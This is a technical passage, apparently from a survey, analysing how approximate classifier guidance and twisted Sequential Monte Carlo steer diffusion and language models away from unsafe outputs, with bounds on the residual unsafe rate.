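These experiments measured gradients, not generated samples. A very fine ripple may harm the samples less than its steering error suggests, because a noisy run crosses many ripples and their pushes largely cancel. They cancel less reliably when steps are long, because each step applies the slope at a single point over its whole length. Errors that point the same way over a wide region don't cancel.

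### When smoothness closes the gap

The true $h$ can't have arbitrarily fine ripples, because adding noise to the data blurs them. Theorem 3.3 of Sahu and colleagues requires the classifier to be similarly smooth. If the data lie within a distance $R$ of the origin, the true $h$ satisfies

$$|\nabla \log h_t| \le \frac{2\alpha_t R}{\sigma_t^2}, \qquad |\nabla^2 \log h_t| \le \frac{\alpha_t^2 R^2}{\sigma_t^4},$$

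where $\nabla^2$ is the sum of the second derivatives over all coordinates. The classifier must be twice continuously differentiable and satisfy the first bound and twice the second. At all but a small share of states, the two quantities must also be no larger than about $\sqrt d/\sigma_t$ and $d/\sigma_t^2$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates.

Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the classifier's average KL divergence at noise level $t$, and suppose that $\varepsilon$ is at most $P(S)/\sqrt2$. With "safe" as the desired label, the theorem gives

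$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\nabla \log h_t - \nabla \log \hat h_t|^2 \,\big|\, S\,\big] \;\le\; \frac{C\,\varepsilon}{\sigma_t^2\,P(S)}\,\big(d + \text{logarithmic terms}\big) .$$

The average is over noisy versions of safe samples, and $C$ is a numerical constant. For a fixed noise level and $P(S)$, the squared steering error is of order $d\varepsilon$.

The proof uses integration by parts to bound the average squared slope of $\log h - \log \hat h$ by its size times its curvature, so limiting the curvature limits the slope. A function that stays small can be steep only if it keeps turning back, which requires curvature. The ripple has height $a$, slope $an$ and curvature $an^2$, so its slope squared equals its height times its curvature.

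Theorem 3.7 shows that no better dependence on $\varepsilon$ is possible under these conditions. In its example, the label is a coin toss independent of $x$, so the true gradient is zero. The classifier adds the term $2\varepsilon \sin(x/\sqrt\varepsilon)$ to the log-odds. This term meets all the smoothness conditions and produces a KL divergence of order $\varepsilon^2$, but its squared slope is of order $\varepsilon$. In this worst case, making the typical steering error ten times smaller requires a KL divergence 10,000 times smaller.

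An experiment with two Gaussian clusters in 50 dimensions supports the positive result. Sahu and colleagues fitted a two-cluster model to between 200 and 5,000 samples and used it as the classifier, repeating each test 20 times. At all four noise levels, the KL divergence and the steering error fell together as the sample grew. The setup is favourable because the fitted model has the same form as the true distribution. For neural networks, they caution that the conditions on typical gradients and curvature may not hold.

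### Smoother and more robust classifiers

Changing a network's activation functions, the simple non-linear functions between its layers, can make it smoother. The common ReLU function has a kink at zero, which makes the network's gradient jump. Sahu and colleagues trained two classifiers on noisy handwritten digits, with the same architecture except for their activation functions. One used smooth activations (GELU and tanh), and the other used ReLU and a clipped version of tanh. The two were almost equally accurate, at 86.7% and 86.1%, with cross-entropy losses of 0.4013 and 0.4018. The smooth one had much smaller gradients and curvature, and guidance with it produced the requested digit more often, as judged by a separate classifier.

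The change can also help an existing classifier. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) replaces ReLU with Softplus, a smooth version of it. This improved the classifier's calibration and lowered the Fréchet distance of the guided images from 7.17 to 6.61.

Adversarial training goes further by penalizing sharp changes in the classifier's output between nearby images. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) add noise to an image, search for a small change that makes the classifier mislabel it, and train the classifier to label the altered image correctly. A classifier with such sharp changes does badly on these altered images, even if its ordinary loss is low.

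They tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Measure | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision (realism) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall (variety) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In a survey with 5,018 answers, people preferred the robust classifier's image in 40.4% of cases and the ordinary classifier's in 32.4%. The improvement was modest and came with some loss of variety. The robust classifier worked best at $\gamma = 1$ and the ordinary one at 0.5, which Kawar and colleagues consider consistent with theory. However, their diffusion model already received the class label as an input. If such a model were perfect, every output would belong to the class and the exact correction would be zero. The test therefore shows that robust gradients produce better pictures,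 but not that they match the h-transform.

*GradCheck* (2024) found that classifiers not trained on noisy images often have unstable gradients, and that stabilising these gradients significantly improved the generated images. According to *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025), an overconfident classifier becomes almost certain of its label too early, and its gradient then vanishes for the remaining steps. In a safety system, such a classifier would barely steer a half-finished harmful image that it had given a safe score of 0.9999.

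Too much smoothing also makes steering worse, because it weakens the push near the edge of the safe set in the last steps, where the h-transform pushes hardest.

### When few outputs are safe, and when nearly all are

The factor $1/P(S)$ appears in the bound because training averages the classifier's error over all noisy states, whereas the steering error matters on runs that lead to safe outputs. If those runs are rare, the error on them can be large while the overall average stays small. The factor is a harmless 1.001 when $P(S) = 0.999$, but it rises to 20 when $P(S) = 0.05$, and the theorem then applies only if the KL divergence is below 0.00125.

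Classifiers can do much better than this worst case. Jaiswal and Farooque raised their threshold for red images until only 1% of the training images and 1.7% of the generator's own images passed. With $\gamma = 2$, 95.5% to 99.0% of the guided images still passed in two training runs of the network.

In most safety uses, nearly all outputs are already safe, so a classifier can be accurate without steering at all. When $\delta = 0.001$, for example, a classifier that always answers 0.999 has a KL divergence below 0.008 but never steers. Even the exact h-transform steers very little: half its squared push, added up over a run, averages $\log(1/P(S))$, or about 0.001. A bound of order $d\varepsilon$ would have to be smaller than this to guarantee that a classifier is better than no steering. For a 256 by 256 colour image, that requires a KL divergence of roughly $10^{-17}$, ignoring constants.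 The theorem therefore shows what makes a classifier good for steering, but it can't be used to certify one for a realistic image generator.

Theorem 3.9 combines the steering error with the sampler's other errors. It compares the actual sampler with an ideal one that has the same guidance scale but an exact score, an exact $h$ and infinitely small steps. The KL divergence of the actual output distribution from the ideal one is at most

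$$C\left(\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{score}}^2 + \gamma^2\, \varepsilon_{\text{guide}}^2 + (2\gamma^2 - 2\gamma + 1)\,D}{P(S)^{\gamma}} + \frac{\gamma^2 (d+R^2)\, e^{-2T}}{P(S)^{2\gamma}}\right) .$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{score}}^2$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{guide}}^2$ are the squared score and steering errors summed over the run, and $D$ comes from the finite step size. The last term comes from starting with ordinary noise and vanishes as the noising process gets longer. A larger $\gamma$ makes the bound much weaker. With $P(S) = 0.5$, the factor in front of the steering error is 2 for $\gamma = 1$ and 800 for $\gamma = 5$.

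### What a larger guidance scale samples

Even the ideal sampler follows the conditional law only at $\gamma = 1$. The sampler multiplies the gradient by $\gamma$ at every intermediate step, which amounts to using $h_t^\gamma$ there, and $h_t^\gamma$ doesn't satisfy the backward recursion. Developers often assume that a larger $\gamma$ instead weights each finished output by $h^\gamma$, which would change nothing for a yes-or-no constraint because $1^\gamma = 1$ and $0^\gamma = 0$. In the two-choice example, weighting the first step by $h^5$ sends 0.36% of runs through B instead of 5.3%. Every output is still safe, but safe outputs through B are about 15 times too rare.

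For diffusion models, a formula in the proof of Theorem 3.9 gives the exact distortion. With an exact $h$ and a fixed start, the sampler multiplies the conditional probability of each safe run by

$$P(S)^{-(\gamma-1)} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\,\gamma(\gamma-1)\int_0^T g_t^2\,|\nabla \log h_t(X_t)|^2\, dt\right) .$$

The integral measures how much steering the run needed. With $P(S) = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 2$, a safe run that needed almost none becomes nearly twice as common, and one that needed the average amount becomes half as common. A larger $\gamma$ thus makes safe outputs rarer if their runs came close to unsafe runs. In a safety system, these outputs would include harmless answers on sensitive subjects.

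*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for samplers that add no fresh noise. In the main example, the two classes occupy separate intervals on either side of zero. The intended distribution is the same for every $\gamma$, but as $\gamma$ grows, nearly all the guided samples gather at the end of the interval farthest from the other class. In a second example, the classes are Gaussians centred at 1 and $-1$, and for large $\gamma$ nearly all the samples lie beyond $\sqrt{\gamma-1}$. The intended distribution would move outwards far more slowly, roughly like $\tfrac12\log\gamma$.

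Chidambaram and colleagues also explain why images deteriorate when $\gamma$ is very large. A strongly guided sample first moves beyond the range of the data and then returns. The score network was trained on few examples outside that range, and its errors can keep the sample from returning. For any non-zero score error, they construct a case in which a large enough $\gamma$ sends almost every sample outside the range of the data.

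Classifier-free guidance, which most image generators use, has the same problem. It replaces the classifier's gradient with the difference between a model's scores with and without the prompt. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for a case in which the prompted outputs form several Gaussian clusters and the unprompted ones a single Gaussian. Scaling the difference by $\gamma$ moves each cluster $\gamma$ times as far from the overall centre, which exaggerates its distinctive features. It also concentrates the samples around the output that the model would produce from a starting noise of exactly zero. The paper reports both effects in large image models.

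In a Gaussian example in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026), strong guidance made the clusters too narrow and moved some samples to places where the original data are rare. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that diffusion models for text also depart from the intended distribution at every guidance strength above the theoretical value.

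## How steering errors turn into unsafe samples

Under the exact h-transform, runs that end in $U$ have probability zero. A steering error changes the drift and makes some of these runs possible again. How often they occur depends on the total error over a run, which can be calculated with Girsanov's theorem.

### Adding up the error over a run

In one short step of length $\Delta$ from the same state, the exact sampler and the one that uses $\hat h$ both draw the next state from a Gaussian with variance $\Delta g_t^2$ in each coordinate, and their means differ by $\Delta g_t^2$ times the steering error. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, so for this step it is $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta g_t^2$ times the squared steering error.

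The divergences of successive steps add up, each averaged over the states that the exact sampler visits. As the steps become infinitely small, the total becomes

$$\kappa = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0^h \,\|\, \hat p_0\big) + \frac12\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^T g_t^2\,\big|\nabla\log h_t(X_t) - \nabla\log\hat h_t(X_t)\big|^2\,dt .$$

The first term compares the corrected starting distribution with the one the sampler uses. With a guidance scale $\gamma$ other than 1, $\gamma\nabla\log\hat h_t$ replaces $\nabla\log\hat h_t$. For a language model, $\kappa$ is the sum over tokens of the average divergence between the exact and approximate next-token distributions.

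The formula for diffusion models requires fresh noise at every step. Without noise, two different drifts produce runs that don't overlap, so the divergence between them is infinite. The formula therefore doesn't cover deterministic samplers, such as the one Guo and colleagues used in their test on stock returns.

### From total error to unsafe rate

Processing two random objects in the same way can't increase the KL divergence between them. The finished outputs of the two samplers therefore differ by at most $\kappa$. Pinsker's inequality, by which total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, turns this into a statement about probabilities. Guo and colleagues follow this route in their Lemma 4.3. If the steering error is at most $\eta$ everywhere and the noise strength at most $g_{\max}$, the total variation distance between the guided output and the conditional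 law is at most

$$\frac{\eta\, g_{\max}\sqrt{T}}{2} .$$

Since the conditional law gives $U$ probability zero, the same bound applies to the residual unsafe rate $r$. With $\eta g_{\max}\sqrt T = 0.2$, at most 10% of the outputs are unsafe. The lemma leaves out the starting term, although the algorithms start from ordinary noise.

For safety alone, a better bound is available. Reduce each output to a single label, safe or unsafe. The exact sampler produces "safe" with probability 1 and the approximate one with probability $1-r$, so the divergence between the two labels is $\log\frac{1}{1-r}$. This can't exceed $\kappa$ either, which gives

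$$r \le 1 - e^{-\kappa} .$$

In the same example, $\kappa$ is at most $0.2^2/2 = 0.02$, and the bound on the unsafe rate falls from 10% to 2%. The relative improvement grows as the error shrinks, because the new bound depends on the square of the error. To guarantee at most one unsafe output in 10,000, $\eta g_{\max}\sqrt T$ has to be below 0.014 with the new bound, but below 0.0002 with the total variation bound.

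No better bound is possible from $\kappa$ alone. If $\hat h$ is the exact h-function for a set that contains all of $S$ plus a few harmful outputs that the harm classifier misses, the guided sampler follows the generator's distribution restricted to that larger set, and its unsafe rate is exactly $1-e^{-\kappa}$. The unsafe rate is also exactly $1-e^{-\kappa}$ when the harm classifier gives all safe outputs the same score. In the two-choice example with such a classifier, 3.2% of the outputs were unsafe, which corresponds to $\kappa = 0.033$. Misses and gradient errors can therefore be measured in the same unit.

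For other errors the bound is too pessimistic, because $\kappa$ also counts distortions among the safe outputs. In the two-choice example, the sampler that only blocks unsafe endings has $\kappa = 0.014$, so the bound allows up to 1.4% unsafe outputs. The sampler produces none, and its only error is in the proportions of the safe outputs.

The assumption that the error never exceeds $\eta$ is hard to satisfy. Near the edge of the safe set, the exact push grows without bound as the run ends, so the error of a network with bounded slopes has no upper limit. Guo and colleagues note in a footnote that their proof needs only a small mean squared error over the exact guided runs at each time. Requiring a small $\kappa$ is weaker still, because $\kappa$ adds up the error over time. In the earlier example of Brownian motion that has to end above 0, such a total stayed small even though the push was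 unbounded.

*WEIRDO* and Zhu and colleagues also bound the total variation error caused by errors in the guidance. *WEIRDO* assumes that every output has a strictly positive weight, which excludes yes-or-no labels. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee allows such labels and holds with high probability over the continuations their method simulates.

### The factor $1/P(S)$

Guo and colleagues want to reach the safe part of the training data as well as the safe part of the model's output. Their Lemma 4.2, the source of the factor $3/(2\rho)$ mentioned earlier, covers the difference between the two. Here $\rho$ is a lower bound on the safe fraction of the data. Theorem 4.4 combines the lemmas:

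$$\mathrm{TV} \le \frac{3}{2\rho}\,\mathrm{TV}_{\text{start}} + \left(\frac{3\,\varepsilon}{2\rho} + \eta\right)\sqrt{\frac{T}{2}} ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the generator's root-mean-square score error and $\mathrm{TV}_{\text{start}}$ the distance between ordinary noise and fully noised data. The theorem as printed has lost the factor $g_{\max}$ from Lemma 4.3, so its last term is valid only if $g_{\max}$ is at most $\sqrt2$.

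The terms with $\rho$ don't add unsafe outputs, because the safe part of the data and the safe part of the model's output both lie entirely in $S$, however much they differ. A poor generator conditioned exactly on safety therefore produces poor but safe samples. The residual unsafe rate depends only on the distance from the generator's own conditional law. A score error can still raise that rate indirectly if the network learned $\hat h$ from noised data and the generator behaves differently from that data.

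In a remark, Guo and colleagues compare this theorem with a second one, which uses Wasserstein distance and has no factor $1/\rho$. They conclude that Wasserstein distance is more suitable when the condition is rare. This is doubtful for safety, because the distance could be tiny even if every output were unsafe, provided the outputs all lay just outside the safe set.

The bound also depends on how rare safe data is, because the theorem assumes a limit on the average of $h^{-3/2}$ over conditioned runs, and the square root of this average enters the constant in the bound. By Jensen's inequality, the average at the start of the run is at least $P(S)^{-3/2}$, which is about 89 when 5% of the data is safe. The theorem also assumes that $h$ is strongly log-concave, which forces $h$ to fall towards zero in every direction. A safe set that contains everything except a small harmful region violates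 this assumption.

### What the correction is worth when harm is rare

What does the bound say about a sampler that doesn't steer at all? Its $\hat h$ is constant, so the steering error is the whole of $\nabla\log h$. The integral in $\kappa$ is then the total cost of exact guidance. Together with the starting term it comes to $\log(1/P(S))$, and therefore

$$r \le 1 - e^{-\log(1/P(S))} = 1 - P(S) = \delta .$$

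This equals the unmodified generator's unsafe rate. *Adaptive Diffusion Guidance via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) derives a formula for how the log-probability of the desired class rises along a guided run. With no guidance beyond the exact amount, the formula gives the same total, including the starting term.

For rare harms this total is close to $\delta$. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, it is only about 0.001 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). A sampler with 1,000 steps reaches that total if its error averages a millionth of a nat per step, and the bound then no longer guarantees any improvement.

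Larger errors can make guidance increase the rate of harmful outputs. Suppose a classifier scores harmful outputs ten times as high as harmless ones. With $\delta = 0.001$, about 1% of the guided outputs are harmful, ten times as many as without guidance. The corresponding $\kappa$ is only 0.01, which would be an excellent result on a prompt with $\delta = 0.5$.

The useful measure is therefore the error relative to the exact push. If the mean squared steering error is a fraction $f$ of the mean squared push, and the start is fixed, then $\kappa = f\log(1/P(S))$ and

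$$r \le 1-(1-\delta)^f \approx f\,\delta$$

for small $\delta$. A push that points in the right direction but is 30% too weak everywhere has $f = 0.09$. It leaves at most 9 harmful outputs in 100,000, compared with 100 in the unmodified generator.

Errors in direction are more serious. If the push has the right length but is off by 60 degrees, the error is as long as the push itself, so $f=1$ and the guarantee is no better than without steering. Halving the length of this push would reduce $f$ to 0.75. Even so, Jaiswal and Farooque's sampler succeeded on handwritten digits with a measured error of roughly that angle. The bound covers the worst case, in which every error favours unsafe outputs, but in practice many errors favour neither safe nor unsafe outputs, or cancel out.

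The same inequality also gives a lower bound on $\kappa$ from a measured unsafe rate. In Jaiswal and Farooque's test on red images, 80.3% of the images met the constraint at $\gamma=1$, so $\kappa$ was at least $\log(1/0.803)$, or about 0.22. The full correction was about 1.2, because just under a third of the unguided images met the constraint. Errors in the gradient, the start and the step size together therefore amounted to at least 18% of the full correction.

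At $\gamma = 2$ the share rose to 97.2%. Image quality was also close to that of exact conditioning, with a Fréchet distance of 48.8, compared with 48.4 for rejection sampling. The bound doesn't explain this result. Even with a perfect $\hat h$, doubling the push gives a steering error as large as the original push, so the bound again allows an unsafe rate of $\delta$. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes guidance as a controlled departure from the h-transform. It lists identifying the distribution that guided samplers produce as an open problem.

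### Why a limited push leaves unsafe samples

No network, however good, can completely remove unsafe outputs from a diffusion model if the steering it applies is limited and the unmodified generator can produce unsafe outputs.

Call the learned push $\hat v$, including any guidance scale, and suppose that $\int g_t^2|\hat v|^2dt$ never exceeds $M$ in any run. Let $L$ be the probability of a run under the unmodified generator divided by its probability under the guided sampler. Averaging $L$ over the guided runs that end in $U$ recovers the base unsafe rate. With the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

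$$\delta = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[L\,\mathbf{1}_U\big] \le \sqrt{\hat{\mathbb{E}}[L^2]}\;\sqrt{r} ,$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is the average over guided runs. Girsanov's formula for $L$ shows that $\hat{\mathbb{E}}[L^2]$ is at most $e^M$. Hence

$$r \ge \delta^2 e^{-M} ,$$

which is above zero whenever $\delta$ is.

In the Brownian example, let the run start at 0 and last one unit of time, so that $\delta = 0.5$. A constant upward push of 1 leaves 15.9% of the runs below 0, and the formula gives a minimum of 9.2%. A push of 3 leaves 0.13%, with a minimum of 0.003%. The remaining risk may be too small to matter, but the stronger push also raises the average endpoint to 3, compared with 0.8 under exact conditioning. The exact push avoids this distortion because it is strong only in the few runs that need it.

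Language models don't face this limit. Their samplers can set a token's probability to zero, which has the effect of an infinitely strong push.

### Floors, early stopping and finite steps

Several standard precautions limit the push on purpose. One is the small constant $\epsilon$ that Jaiswal and Farooque add to $\hat h$, by default $10^{-8}$. If $\hat h$ is exact and $\gamma=1$, its effect has a simple form. The backward recursion is linear, and a constant satisfies it, so $h+\epsilon$ satisfies it too. Guidance with $h+\epsilon$ is therefore an exact h-transform for different final scores, $1+\epsilon$ for safe outputs and $\epsilon$ for unsafe ones. With a fixed start, the residual unsafe rate is

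$$r = \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\delta+\epsilon} .$$

For $\delta = 0.5$, this is one in 100 million at the default setting and about 1% at $\epsilon = 0.01$. When only 2% of outputs are safe, $\epsilon = 0.01$ leaves a third of the guided outputs unsafe, so the floor has to be small compared with $P(S)$.

When $\hat h$ drops below a set minimum, Zhu and colleagues use the minimum instead in the denominator of $\nabla\hat h/\hat h$. If the minimum is 0.01 and the true value is 0.001, the steering term is a tenth as strong as it should be. They attribute the instability that makes this necessary to the pretrained model, since a small $h$ means that the model rarely satisfies the condition. That explains a small $h$ early in the run, but late in the run $h$ approaches zero near any unsafe output, even if the generator is safe 99.9% of the time.

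A cap on the length of the gradient does no harm if it is high enough. For data of diameter $D$, Jaiswal and Farooque show that the exact gradient is never longer than $\alpha_t D/\sigma_t^2$, where $\alpha_t$ is the shrinking factor and $\sigma_t$ is the noise level, so a cap at this value changes nothing. But this bound grows without limit as the noise disappears, so any fixed cap becomes too low in the last steps.

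Some samplers avoid the last steps by stopping early, as the method of Chang and colleagues does. The Brownian example shows the cost, even with exact guidance up to that point. If the sampler stops when time $\tau$ is left and returns the current state, the share of unsafe outputs is

$$\frac{\arcsin\sqrt{\tau}}{\pi} .$$

Stopping with 1% of the time left gives 3.2% unsafe samples, and stopping with 0.01% left gives 0.3%. To reduce the rate tenfold, the sampler has to stop a hundred times closer to the end.

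Even samplers that run to the end take steps of finite length, and a Gaussian step has some chance of landing in any region, wherever its mean lies. If the mean of the last step lies three standard deviations inside a safe set with a straight boundary, the sample still lands outside the set 0.13% of the time.

Smaller steps help, though standard theory doesn't show how much for a yes-or-no constraint. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* bounds the KL divergence between a guided sampler with finite steps and its continuous-time limit, and shows that the two nearly agree with accurate scores and enough steps. The proof assumes the scores are Lipschitz-continuous, meaning their rate of change between nearby states never exceeds a fixed bound. The exact push breaks this condition near the edge of the safe set, where its rate of change in the Brownian example grows like $1/\tau$.

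### States that training rarely covered

A network learns $\hat h$ from runs of the unmodified generator or from noised data, but the sampler uses it on guided runs. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their loss controls the error on unmodified runs, while their proof requires a small error on exact guided runs. They conjecture that a flexible enough network learns the gradient correctly at every point, in which case the difference wouldn't matter.

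For exact guidance the conjecture isn't necessary. At every time $t$, the h-transform makes a state $x$ more common than in the unmodified generator by the factor

$$\frac{h_t(x)}{P(S)} \le \frac{1}{P(S)} .$$

The mean squared steering error on exact guided runs is therefore at most $1/P(S)$ times the error on unmodified runs. This factor is small unless safe outputs are rare. Guided runs also give less weight, in proportion to $h$, to states where a safe ending is unlikely, which helps because errors in $\hat h$ distort the push most at those states.

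The approximate sampler has no such limit. In the Brownian example, 0.13% of unmodified runs end above 3, and exact conditioning can at most double this share, to 0.27%. With the constant push of 3, half of the runs end above 3. A network trained on unmodified runs would have had almost no examples of the states that the sampler now often visits.

Errors can then compound. A slightly wrong push early on moves a run into a region with little training data, where the network's gradient is mostly unreliable. The next push may move it further away, and the training loss does not penalize this. The bound $1-e^{-\kappa}$ still holds because it requires no assumption about what happens away from the exact sampler's paths. But it is informative only when $\kappa$ is small, and a large $\gamma$ makes $\kappa$ large even with a perfect $\hat h$.

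The same shift affects the generator's own score network. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses it for samplers that add no noise. Changing the guidance strength alters both the combined error of the scores and the distribution of states on which that error acts, and the paper separates these two effects.

Tests usually miss the problem. Jaiswal and Farooque checked the calibration of $\hat h$ on 2,000 unguided runs of the generator, so the good result with 1,000 steps doesn't show that $\hat h$ is accurate where guidance at $\gamma=5$ takes the sampler.

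One remedy would be to collect training states from guided runs. The unmodified generator would still have to finish each run from the guided state to produce the labels, because $h$ is the probability of a safe ending without further guidance. Guo and colleagues deliberately avoid training on guided runs because each update of the network would change the data for the next one, which they argue makes learning less stable and harder to analyse.

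### Safety guarantees for robot planning

Robot planners use diffusion models to generate whole trajectories, and an unsafe output may be a path through an obstacle. *Training-Free Guided Diffusion for Planning*, presented at ICML 2026, treats the h-transform as ideal guidance and analyses how far approximate guidance departs from it. The paper reports explicit error bounds and uses them to derive probabilistic guarantees that a trajectory will satisfy the prescribed constraints. It also recasts guidance as a stochastic optimal control problem, which avoids additional training, and demonstrates the method on robot navigation, including tasks described in words.

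A probabilistic guarantee suits approximate guidance, since a limited push can't rule out collisions altogether. By the bound derived above, a trajectory is safe with probability at least $e^{-\kappa}$. The guarantee weakens when a robot plans repeatedly. If each plan has $\kappa = 0.001$, a single plan is safe with probability at least 99.9%, but the lower bound on the probability that 100 plans in a row are all safe is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%.

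*DiRecT* (2026) also starts from optimal control but enforces the constraint by optimisation. Only the finished trajectory has to be feasible. The method replaces the intractable control problem with a sequence of smaller ones, each a search for a clean trajectory that meets the constraint and stays close to the learned dynamics. In the paper's tests, this improved both constraint satisfaction and task success over existing diffusion planners. The constraint must be one that an optimiser can work with, such as a minimum distance from a wall.

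## Reweighting, final checks and measuring what remains

Approximate guidance leaves unsafe outputs because nothing corrects the sampler's wrong steps after it takes them. Sequential Monte Carlo adds a correction by generating $K$ partial outputs, called particles, in parallel and giving each one a weight that compensates for the steps taken so far. From time to time it copies particles with high weights and drops those with low weights. Researchers call the learned h-function $\hat h$ a twist when it helps to set these weights.

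### How the learned h cancels

At each step, the sampler draws every particle's next state $x'$ from a proposal $q(x' \mid x)$. The proposal can be the unmodified generator, a guided version of it, or any other sampler with known probabilities. The sampler then multiplies the particle's weight by

$$w = \frac{p(x' \mid x)}{q(x' \mid x)}\cdot\frac{\hat h_{t+1}(x')}{\hat h_t(x)} .$$

The first fraction is the generator's transition probability divided by the one the sampler uses. At the last step, the exact check $\mathbf{1}[x_T \in S]$ replaces $\hat h_T$. To resample, the sampler draws $K$ particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights, then makes the weights equal again. At the end it returns one particle, also drawn in proportion to weight.

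Along a run from a fixed start, the factors multiply to

$$\frac{\mathbf{1}[x_T \in S]}{\hat h_0(x_0)}\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t)}{q(x_{t+1} \mid x_t)} .$$

Every intermediate value of $\hat h$ cancels. The remaining weight converts the proposal's probabilities back into the generator's and is zero for unsafe outputs. Resampling preserves this weighting on average, because a particle with twice the average weight gets two copies on average. As the number of particles $K$ grows, the distribution of the returned output approaches the conditional law, even if $\hat h$ is badly wrong. A better $\hat h$ only reduces the number of particles needed.

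Suppose that in the two-choice example $\hat h$ wrongly rates A as more dangerous than B, with values of 0.5 at A and 1 at B. The proposal follows $\hat h$ at the first step and the unmodified generator at the last. It goes to B in 18.2% of runs instead of the correct 5.3%. At the last step, a safe ending reached through A gets a weight of $1/0.5 = 2$, and one reached through B gets a weight of 1. If the sampler uses one particle and starts again after an unsafe ending, 10.1% of its outputs come through B. With two particles the share is 7.6%, and it approaches 5.3% as the number of particles $K$ grows.

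None of these samplers returns an unsafe output, because unsafe endings have zero weight. With an exact check, the number of particles affects only the proportions among safe outputs. In diffusion models, the weights also correct the errors from finite step sizes, because $p$ and $q$ are both known Gaussians at every step.

The final score never cancels, so if a harm classifier's score $c$ replaces the exact check, the particles converge to the distribution proportional to $p(x)\,c(x)$, which still includes unsafe outputs that the classifier misses. With the imperfect scores used earlier for the two-choice example, adding particles brings the unsafe rate closer to 3.2% rather than to zero.

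### Where the weights collapse

The number of particles needed can be very large, because weights multiply along a run and small mismatches compound. Suppose each of 500 tokens contributes an independent factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative, is then about $K/1.01^{500}$, or 0.7% of $K$, which is about seven for 1,000 particles. Resampling along the way drops low-weight particles before they use more computation, but the survivors descend from a few ancestors and share the same opening.

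Resampling also depends on $\hat h$ detecting danger early. If $P(S) = 0.05$ and $\hat h$ is the same everywhere, an unmodified proposal gives all particles equal weights until the last step, when on average 95% of the weights drop to zero. The method is then rejection sampling with a fixed number of draws, and with 20 particles it has a 36% chance of producing no safe output.

Adding particles doesn't help when $\hat h$ is 0 at a state that has safe continuations. Particles there get zero weight and are dropped, and the factor that should restore them at the next step would divide by zero. With $\hat h = 0$ at B, the sampler never returns the safe outputs that pass through B. Thimmaiah and colleagues therefore require every twist before the last step to be positive. A tiny positive value meets this requirement but helps little in practice. With $\hat h = 1$ at A and 0.001 at B, a guided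 proposal visits B about once in 9,000 runs, so a sampler with 100 particles nearly always misses it. Overestimating $\hat h$ at a dangerous state is a safer error, because the exact final check still removes the unsafe endings.

### Twisted samplers for language models and diffusion models

In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to learn twists for language models when only the finished text has a score. Their contrastive training raises $\hat h$ on the openings of texts from the target distribution and lowers it on openings that the current $\hat h$ overweights.

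They also found a way to measure how close the sampler is to its target. The product of the average weights at each step is an unbiased estimate of the target's total probability, which is $P(S)$ in safety conditioning. The logarithm of this estimate is too low on average, so it gives a lower bound on $\log P(S)$. For an upper bound, they place one exact sample from the target among the particles and keep it through every resampling. The KL divergences between the returned output and the target, one in each direction, add up to at most the gap between the bounds. If the gap is 0.02, one of the two divergences is at most 0.01, and by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most about 7%. But the final score defines the target, so a sampler can match its target exactly and still reproduce all of a classifier's misses.

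Their main test conditioned on harm instead of safety. A small story-writing model had to produce stories that a classifier considered toxic with more than 99% confidence. Rejection sampling can take hundreds of thousands of draws to find such a story, and importance sampling from the unmodified model, without resampling, generally found none. Resampling with learned twists eventually made the bounds tight, and a proposal that followed the twists made them tight with orders of magnitude fewer particles. With that proposal, resampling made no difference, since the proposal already contained the information in $\hat h$.

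The training method mattered too. For a softer target that weighted stories by their toxicity score, Zhao and colleagues measured how far the distribution of single guided draws was from the target. The KL divergence was 1.11 with contrastive training and 3.24 with FUDGE, an earlier method that trains $\hat h$ as an ordinary classifier on final labels.

TWISTER, the decoder of Thimmaiah and colleagues, uses the same weights to remove the re-freezing bias of the step-exact decoder for masked diffusion language models. Its proposal is the step-exact decoder, and its twist is $Z(x;x)$, the chance of a valid text if the network's predictions at $x$ never changed. Putting both into the weight formula leaves

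$$w = \frac{Z(x';x')}{Z(x';x)} ,$$

which is the re-freezing ratio. In the three-token example, weights of 9/5 for a and 1 for b turn the decoder's probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 into shares of 3/5 and 2/3, and dividing by their sum gives a the correct 9/19.

The next step uses the new predictions anyway, so the correction takes no extra network runs per particle. Four particles still take about four times as many runs as one. The step-exact decoder never produces an invalid text, so the last weight is always 1 and the particles can't all be lost at the end. Thimmaiah and colleagues prove that the weighted process targets exactly the h-transform's distribution over runs. The four or eight particles in their experiments approximate this distribution.

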